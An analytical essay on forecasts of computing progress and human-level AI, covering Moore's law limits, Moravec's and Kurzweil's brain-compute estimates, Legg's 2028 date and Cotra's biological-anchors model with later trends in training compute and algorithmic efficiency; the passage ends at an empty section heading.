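In IEEE Spectrum (1969), the IBM physicist Robert Keyes calculated that heat would stop progress at about ten times the speed of the fastest circuits of the day, unless engineers made "radical deviations" from their methods. Computer circuits had become about a thousand times faster since the first ones with transistors, mostly by getting smaller, but each still used about as much power as before, so heat per unit of area was rising quickly. Keyes suggested cooling the circuits to very low temperatures.

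Keyes assumed that power per circuit would stay the same. Five years later, Dennard scaling offered a way to reduce it. Heat did eventually end the rise in clock speeds, but only in about 2004, much later than Keyes had expected.

Moore made similar mistakes about smaller features. He once believed that chipmakers could not print lines much narrower than one micrometre, about two wavelengths of visible light. After the move to ultraviolet light, he put the limit at 250 nanometres, as did Erich Bloch of IBM in 1988. Chipmakers passed both limits. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* mentions forecasts from 1977 and 1986 that printing with light would soon end. Manufacturers still print with light, now at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

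In about 1968 Moore calculated that the insulating layer in a transistor could not be thinner than 100 nanometres, because random variations in the number of atoms would make it unreliable. By 2003 the layer was about 2 nanometres thick. Moore had treated the atoms as if they fell onto the silicon at random, but he admitted that, as a chemist, he should have known the insulator forms in a chemical reaction that produces a very even layer.

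These forecasters usually calculated correctly from an assumption that engineers later made false. Their failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a final limit based on one technique. But most of the forecasts were about whether chips could improve at all, so their failure doesn't show that the doubling time will stay at two years. The industry analyst Dan Hutcheson, writing for Chip History, puts his record on Moore's law at 38 to 0. But someone who predicts each year that progress won't stop can be right every time, even as the doubling time grows from two years to seven.

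Moore's later forecasts were better because he stopped expecting a sudden end. In 2003 he doubted that conventional transistors would work below 30 nanometres and pointed to a design with the gate on three sides, which Intel began selling in 2012. He said that none of the obstacles was "an abrupt wall" and that progress would "degrade rather gracefully". In 2005 he predicted that the industry would reach a fundamental limit in another ten to 20 years. Progress did slow within that period, but rising costs and smaller gains from each node contributed to the slowdown long before transistors reached the size of atoms.

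### Faster programs on the same chips

In 2016, Charles Leiserson, a computer scientist at MIT, declared Moore's law over, according to Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink*. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues (2020) looked for gains that don't depend on smaller transistors. Programmers had long written software that was quick to develop but slow to run, because the next generation of hardware would make up for it. To show how much speed this wasted, Leiserson's team multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer and improved the program step by step.

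| Version of the program | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 4.4 |
| Work divided among the cores | 70 | 7.8 |
| Work reordered to make better use of fast memory | 3.8 | 18 |
| Compiler uses instructions that handle several numbers at once | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Programmer chooses these instructions | 0.41 | 2.7 |

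The last version is more than 60,000 times as fast as the first, on the same hardware. That is about 16 doublings, or 32 years of progress at one doubling every two years.

Few programs have that much to gain. Matrix multiplication divides very well among cores, and most people who need it already use software that experts have optimised, so the simple Python program is an unusually slow starting point. Leiserson and colleagues also describe better algorithms and specialised chips, but expect the gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Programmers have to find these gains separately for each kind of task. The last version of the matrix program already ran at about 40 percent of the computer's theoretical maximum speed, so further work on the software could make it at most two and a half times as fast.

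## Moravec and Kurzweil: dating human-level AI from the price of computing

Several forecasters used the falling price of computing to predict when machines would match human intelligence. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known calculation. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing a brain does and calculated that a $1,000 computer would do as much by the 2020s.

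### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals edges and movements in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

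1 million × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

For this figure, Moravec assumed efficient programs that do the work of whole groups of neurons. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one. He was therefore estimating the speed a computer would need if the right programs already existed.

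Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess the machine was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check could hardly have failed.

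### From a speed to a date

The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and could already do a few million MIPS. Moravec expected machines ten years later to be more than powerful enough to imitate a person, but he doubted that anyone would use one for that when people were so much cheaper. He therefore asked when a powerful enough computer would cost about $1,000.

In 1990, by his figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes 26.6 doublings, so

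year = 1990 + 26.6 × doubling time.

Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every year in the late 1990s. These rates give dates for human-level AI of 2043, 2030 and 2017, respectively. His own estimate, the 2020s, requires capacity to double every 12 to 18 months for three decades.

If the brain does F times as much computing as Moravec thought, the date moves back by log₂ F doubling times.

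| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 years later | 10 years later | 13 years later |
| 1,000 | 10 years later | 15 years later | 20 years later |
| 1 million | 20 years later | 30 years later | 40 years later |

The predicted date also depends on the budget. Somebody willing to pay $20 million instead of $1,000 could have the machine 14 doublings, or 14 to 29 years, earlier, which is a larger shift than a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would cause.

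Kurzweil thought such errors mattered even less. In an exchange printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil assumed. Kurzweil answered that a thousandfold error would delay human-level AI by nine years, and a billionfold error by 26. Those figures depend on his claim that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If it stayed at two years, a billionfold error would mean a delay of 60 years.

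Moravec had made the same kind of calculation before with other inputs, which he lists in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). The table also includes Kurzweil's figures from 2001, which assume 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection.

| Forecast | Operations per second for a brain | Cost of the computer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
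| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2023 |

The first date assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never happened. Moravec was still hopeful in 1978. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that existing computers were a million times less powerful than the brain, but he thought engineers could close that gap in ten years and achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

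Moravec based both of his estimates on the retina. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up from it by the number of neurons, and in 1998 by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The change raised his estimate of the computing needed tenfold, and he also cut the price tenfold. Together these made the target 100 times harder to reach, which should have delayed his date by ten years at a doubling every 18 months. The date hardly moved, because the price of computing had started to fall faster. Kurzweil then required 200 times as much computing as Moravec, but he assumed faster growth and so also arrived at a date in the 2020s. The agreement between these dates is therefore weak evidence for any of them.

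### Thirty years at one MIPS

AI needs programs as well as fast hardware, so Moravec also had to explain why he expected it to arrive along with the hardware. He argued that computing power had always limited how fast AI progressed. Between 1960 and 1990 the price of the computers that AI researchers used fell from millions of dollars to thousands, but their speed stayed at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec blamed for the field's slow progress. After 1990 their speed doubled every year, to 500 MIPS in 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. In his experience, a robot could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100.

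In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) doubted that computing power sets the pace of AI. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech precisely because those fields seemed limited by computing power. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Moravec's evidence did not show that faster machines would help with those. Hanson also noted the awkward implication that, if computing power did set the pace, a government could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

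Moravec calculated how much time the suggestion would save. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have brain-level hardware in year 20. Firing seven-eighths of them and spending the savings on computers would bring that forward to year 17, and keeping only ten researchers would bring it forward to year 14. But he did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He thereby conceded a good part of Hanson's point, because a date that depends on trial and error can't be predicted from the price of computing alone. Moravec still held that computing power was the limiting factor "under current circumstances".

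### Vinge's thirty years and Kurzweil's two dates

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, forecast greater-than-human intelligence without estimating the brain's computing power. *The coming technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes four ways such intelligence might arise, three of which depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and largely on that basis Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years. He would be surprised, he wrote, if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He gives no threshold or doubling time, so a reader can't check why the curve leads to 30 years rather than 15 or 60.

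Kurzweil gave two dates, and they concern different things. By 2029 he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. By 2045 he expected the Singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the second date from his 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. The machines produced in one year then supply

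(10¹² / 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second,

which is Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶, so a year's production supplies 10³⁵, a billion times as much. Kurzweil put the Singularity there.

AI Impacts found no reason for choosing a billion. If a year's output of machines equals all human brains in the early 2030s, that should already be disruptive enough. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ would also take 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months, far faster than the industry has ever managed.

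Kurzweil said that his 2029 date depended on software as well as hardware. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. By his account, the resolution of brain scanners doubled every year, and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never estimated how many years this work would take, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

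### How Shane Legg arrived at 2028

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and has predicted human-level AI for about 2028 since long before such dates were common. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he traced the belief to about 2001, when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

Legg took from the book the claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He argued that any algorithm able to use more computing and data would therefore become steadily more valuable, so people would look for such algorithms and probably find them. Better algorithms would in turn attract more investment in computing and data. From the trends, he concluded that in the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences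 in a lifetime. He expected that to start making AGI (artificial general intelligence) possible, by which he meant a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do.

The date did come from exponential curves, Kurzweil's in particular, but in this account Legg did not multiply the brain's neurons by their connections and work out when a $1,000 machine would match the total. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) discusses a 2009 post in which Legg expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second to be commonplace by 2020. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, and related methods could fill the role of the brain's cortex in an AI system. Al Fin, a blogger,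 thought that searching for algorithms was a mistake because, in his view, human intelligence is not algorithmic.

Unlike the other forecasters, Legg gave a probability distribution. In 2009 his 90 percent range ran from 2018 to 2036. In 2011 he described a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025. Counted from 2011, these two numbers imply a median of about 2027 and a 90 percent range from roughly 2020 to 2040. Because this range is so wide, quoting only the 2028 mean makes his forecast sound much bolder than it was.

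Legg now uses a narrower term, "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* defines it as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which covers achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional figure of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He can now judge from working AI systems, so the new figure relies much less on the curves than the old one did.

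### Where would the software come from?

One of Moravec's first critics was Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence. He recalled that Japan's fifth-generation computer project had also advertised the speed of its machines, in logical inferences per second, and that little had come of it. He argued that the right structure was necessary as well as speed, and that nobody knew how to represent common sense or everyday knowledge. Moravec replied that most of his colleagues underestimated scale. A human brain, he said, is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while the computers AI researchers had used were 100 million times too weak to match a human brain.

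In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software followed something like a reverse Moore's law, getting slower and more bloated as processors improved. On that view, hardware was never the constraint, so its falling price is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Kurzweil did not dispute that software was the harder part, and he remarked in Edge's *The Singularity* that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that whether the software would exist was more controversial.

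Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made the objection more specific in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that human-level software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a design created from scratch. Faster computers do not give neuroscientists an understanding of the brain, and Allen thought that reaching one by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, which he saw no sign of.

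Kurzweil answered the same month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen feared, because it has to fit into the genome, which compresses to some tens of millions of bytes. The first point is a good reply to Lanier, though a planning problem is precisely defined, unlike intelligence. The second is less convincing, because even a compact design can be very hard to work out from the finished brain, and much of what an adult knows comes from experience rather than genes.

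*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) offered a different reply, arguing that Allen's demand for understanding was too strong because engineers can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. That conclusion has proved correct, although nobody has scanned and simulated a human brain. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and other data, and their developers still understand only part of what the networks have learned. This approach is closest to the third option on Allen's list, creating something from scratch. It didn't have to wait for neuroscience, and it needed enormous amounts of computing, which is roughly what Moravec had expected.

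### How much computing does a brain do?

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ too much to be a good basis for dating human-level AI. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson, objected that the retina is a thin, highly optimised sheet and may not represent the dense network of the cortex. He counted 100 million columns of neurons, each linked to about 1 percent of the others, or 10¹⁴ links in total. Assuming 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, he estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁶ instructions per second, 100 times Moravec's figure.

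Moravec replied that counting signals is misleading, because a brain may need many of them to produce one useful result. He wanted to compare results instead, and the retina was the only part of the brain for which engineers had an equivalent program. He admitted that the retina might compute either more or less per cubic centimetre than the rest of the brain.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared several such estimates, including one of about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil's 2005 book uses 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what brain regions do, and 10¹⁹ for one that reproduces the details inside each neuron. That last figure is ten million times Moravec's first estimate, a difference of 23 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, choosing one figure over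 the other moves the forecast date by 35 years.

### The forecasts in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast did well for graphics chips. A thousand dollars in 1998 had about the buying power of $2,000 today. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, has a peak speed of about 105 trillion calculations per second with 32-bit numbers, just over his target of 10¹⁴. That price excludes the rest of the computer, and programs rarely reach peak speed. Ordinary processors fall far short. If $1,000 bought about 2,000 MIPS in 2000, the 100-fold gain that Coyle and Hampton measured since then brings it to 200,000 MIPS, a five-hundredth of the target. Moravec had expected general-purpose chips to overtake special hardware, because in his experience they did so within about five years.

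Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2023. He had in mind very simple calculations, but even with 4-bit numbers the same card performs less than a tenth as many. A list of his predictions in Computerwoche also includes computers simulating an entire human brain by 2025, which nobody has done. Legg's premise about hardware was too optimistic as well, since no supercomputer reached 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard 64-bit test until 2022.

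The dates for AI itself look better. AI systems now do original work in mathematics that would make any specialist famous. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026 they helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems. A 16-year-old using an AI pipeline on her laptop settled several conjectures in combinatorics. VentureBeat adds that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated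 it the most.

Still, none of these predictions has clearly come true. Vinge's 30 years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence in any general sense, though his outer limit of 2030 is still ahead. Kurzweil's date is 2029. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute conversations, but Kurzweil's bet on his prediction requires two-hour interviews.

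Moravec's case is less clear because he gave two dates. He expected the hardware in the 2020s. He compared the growth of computers' abilities to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half-century, or by about 2050. Computers learned to prove theorems before they mastered the abilities on the peaks, which fits his picture. Their fluent conversation fits it less well, since he expected social interaction to be among the last abilities they gained. Legg's minimal AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so it could arrive on time even if computers still lacked some of the abilities Moravec placed on the peaks.

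If human-level AI arrives in 2028, Legg's reasoning would deserve considerable credit, because its intermediate steps also came true. People found algorithms that improve with more computing and data, and trained models on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, when he said they would. Kurzweil would deserve less credit, because hardware fell short of his forecast and the software did not come from reverse-engineering the brain. Vinge gave too few intermediate steps to test his reasoning in this way.

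Moravec was right about the importance of computing power, and he even foresaw that large machines would train programs for smaller ones to run. But he was wrong about who would pay. By his own account, in 2004 a $6 million cluster of Macintosh computers passed his 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power, yet for years afterwards nothing like human-level AI followed. When human-level AI began to look possible, the progress came from companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, not from researchers who had waited for a $1,000 machine. Training needed far more computing than his estimate for a single brain, and companies were willing to buy far more than he had imagined. The first error would make his predicted date too early and the second would make it too late, and his method gives no reason to expect them to cancel out.

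## Cotra's 2020 forecast: chip prices, spending and algorithms as separate trends

Moravec asked when a machine as powerful as the brain would cost $1,000, so the price of computing was the only trend in his calculation. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used three trends in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*: the price-performance of chips, the money a company will spend on training one AI system, and the efficiency of algorithms. Her report is the most detailed AI forecast in which Moore's law is one input among several.

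In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now.

### Anchors for training compute

Whereas Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, Cotra estimated the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to produce one with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so she weighted several reference points from biology, called anchors, by how plausible she found them.

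| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
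| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have ever done | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to reproduce. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure, and a person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds:

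10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

OpenAI had already used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and the model was far from transforming the economy, which helps explain the low weight.

The neural-network anchors allow for machines that learn less efficiently than people. Roughly,

training compute = computation per second × seconds per attempt × number of attempts.

If it takes an hour instead of a second to find out whether an attempt worked, training takes 3,600 times as much computation. For the evolution anchor, Cotra counted only nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that including all other animals would barely change the total.

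These anchors differ enormously, but their average falls near the middle ones. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's target at about twelve orders of magnitude.

### Adding the doublings

Cotra assumed that chip price-performance would double every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1 percent of GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

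When several growing quantities multiply, their doublings per year add. With doubling times T₁, T₂ and T₃, total growth after t years is

2^(t/T₁) × 2^(t/T₂) × 2^(t/T₃) = 2^(t × (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃)).

A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings. If algorithms also double in efficiency every two and a half years, the waits are as follows.

| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Years to a million-fold gain |
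|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | 2.5 years | 0.4 | 50 |
| Algorithms | 2.5 years | 0.4 | 50 |
| Spending | 2 years | 0.5 | 40 |
| All three | 9 months | 1.3 | 15 |

A million-fold gain would take 50 years from improvements in chips alone, but it takes 15 when growth in spending and better algorithms are included. Once spending reaches its ceiling, the rate falls to 0.8 doublings a year, and the next million-fold gain takes 25 years.

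Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings, which would take 31 years at 1.3 doublings a year, until 2051. In her own, more detailed calculation, Cotra estimated how much computation a company could afford each year, adjusted for better algorithms, and how much of her probability distribution lay below that amount. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that this gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. These are the dates by which somebody could afford to train such a system, and building it might take longer.

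Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040. She gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she thought that training with quick feedback might be enough. She had also loosened her definition of transformative AI, which accounts for part of the 12-year change.

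### Training compute since 2012

Before Cotra's report, researchers had noticed that training compute was growing much faster than chips were improving. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given about sevenfold growth.

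That pace did not last. Had it continued from late 2017 to September 2026, training compute would have grown another three-billion-fold. Our World in Data's highest current estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is only a few thousand times the largest run of 2017. In 2012 researchers were training on a couple of graphics cards, and budgets that small can grow very quickly for a few years.

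The trend since then is slower but still steep. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The rate depends on which models are compared. GPT-6 Astra took about 3,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, or 3.6-fold growth a year, but GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, which makes later growth look slower. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate of training computation, including many of the newest leading ones.

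### More chips or better chips

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. The growth in cost equals 1.8 doublings a year and the improvement in chips equals 0.6, so measured in doublings, about three-quarters of the growth in compute came from higher spending.

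Other data show nearly the same split. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on 500 machines built from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power use doubled every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows the same split in shipments of Google's AI chips within a single quarter of 2026.

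| What grew | Growth in computing | Growth in what buyers used or paid for | Share of doublings from buying more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs, per year | 5-fold | 3.5-fold (cost) | 78% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, per year | 2.5-fold | 2-fold (cost) | 75% |
| OpenAI's data centres, per year | 4-fold | 3-fold (power) | 79% |
| Google's AI chips, one quarter | 2-fold | 1.65-fold (number of chips) | 72% |

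These rows use different denominators, which matters because a newer chip can cost more and draw more power than the one it replaces. Epoch AI contributed to most of the data, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. Even so, unless the split is badly wrong, companies got most of their additional computing by buying more hardware.

Cotra's assumption about chips held up well. Her doubling time for price-performance, two and a half years, lies between Epoch AI's 1.7 years and the three years implied by Pilz and colleagues' figures. Epoch's estimate rests on a short and uneven record, in which price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Some of that gain came from circuits specialised for AI, since transistor density was growing much more slowly. Moore's law in its original sense therefore accounts for less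 than a quarter of the growth in training compute.

### How long buyers can keep buying more

If the cost of a training run starts at $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, it reaches 1 percent of American GDP, about $300 billion, in four and a half years. Cotra had allowed 16 years for the same increase. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, growth in training compute depends mainly on better chips. If chips kept improving at their recent rate, training compute would double about every 20 months instead of every five.

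Money is already getting tighter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash from their operations. Companies in that position can borrow or sell shares, but they need investors who expect AI revenue to grow about as fast as their spending.

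Electricity sets another limit. The leading supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. Doubling power every year from there gives about 950 megawatts in November 2026, and the largest data centres were approaching a gigawatt by then. On the same trends, the leading machine in 2030 would need 10 gigawatts and cost more than $200 billion. Epoch AI thinks the trends can continue through 2030, which is plausible on these numbers. It is not plausible that they will continue to 2035, when the machine would need 300 gigawatts, more than half of average American electricity use, and cost $7 trillion.

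Growth in the supply of AI chips appears to have slowed. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with sixfold in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next chips.

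These figures cover new chips, but developers can also use old ones. The total stock can grow faster than sales for a while, as it did after 2022, when Epoch AI estimated that it grew 3.3-fold a year. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock must eventually settle at the same rate. It has nearly done so, with capacity growing 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

A single company's computing can grow faster than the world's total only if the company's share rises. If a company had a tenth of the world's AI computing and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would need every AI chip in existence after a little over five years.

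Developers have also trained for longer, and that source of growth runs out sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power used for frontier training grew 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as the total stock of NVIDIA chips. Longer runs added to that. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely, partly because a developer who trains for that long could instead have started later with better chips and methods. A three-month run can double in length only twice before it reaches a year.

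Construction plans also point to somewhat slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the record was equivalent to 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and Meta expects to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at one site by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the record would be doubling every 11 months. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so faster growth before 2028 would have to come mostly from projects already under way.

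### The input Cotra studied least

Cotra's largest error concerned algorithms. She wrote that she had done very little research on them and had spent less time on them than on any other input.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The most efficient 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could test new methods directly on image recognition but had no transformative model to test them on. She assumed an efficiency gain of about 30 percent a year.

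Epoch AI later estimated that algorithmic efficiency in frontier AI improved threefold a year, halving the computation needed every seven and a half months. Even without Cotra's adjustment, the AlexNet figure would have implied only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Measured in doublings, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error, and the choice of evidence accounts for the rest.

Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, with most of the obvious improvements already made, while leading AI systems still had a lot of room to improve. That seems right. A researcher in 2020 could have guessed that the rate of improvement would vary between tasks, but had hardly any data to estimate how much.

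In 2023 Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox checked both versions against Epoch AI's data in 2025. The forecasters had expected effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. This was faster than the long-run doubling times imply because they expected spending to jump at first. Crox estimated growth of 10.7-fold a year, from hardware growth of about 3.6-fold multiplied by algorithmic progress of about 3.0-fold. His hardware rate is below Epoch AI's fivefold, probably because he included projections for the next few years.

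The dates below come from a simpler calculation, in which effective compute increases at a constant rate from 2020 until it has grown by twelve orders of magnitude.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run doubling times | 2.5-fold | 2051 |
| Growth the forecasters expected at first | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| The same, with algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
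| Hardware and algorithms corrected | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for nearly all of the change in the forecast. Crox, using Davidson's full model, got 2030. By September 2026, training compute had grown 3,000-fold since GPT-3 and algorithms had improved about 1,000-fold, together covering about six and a half of the twelve orders of magnitude.

Algorithmic progress may not be fully separate from spending. Davidson (2026) discusses methods that help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a design that saves 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP becomes a fourfold improvement at 10²⁵. If many algorithms are like this, some of the measured progress came from the growth in training runs, and a slowdown in spending would slow algorithmic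 progress too. Davidson thinks the effect is small over the few months between a company's own measurements. It could matter much more over a forecast of 10 or 20 years.

### The price of a benchmark score

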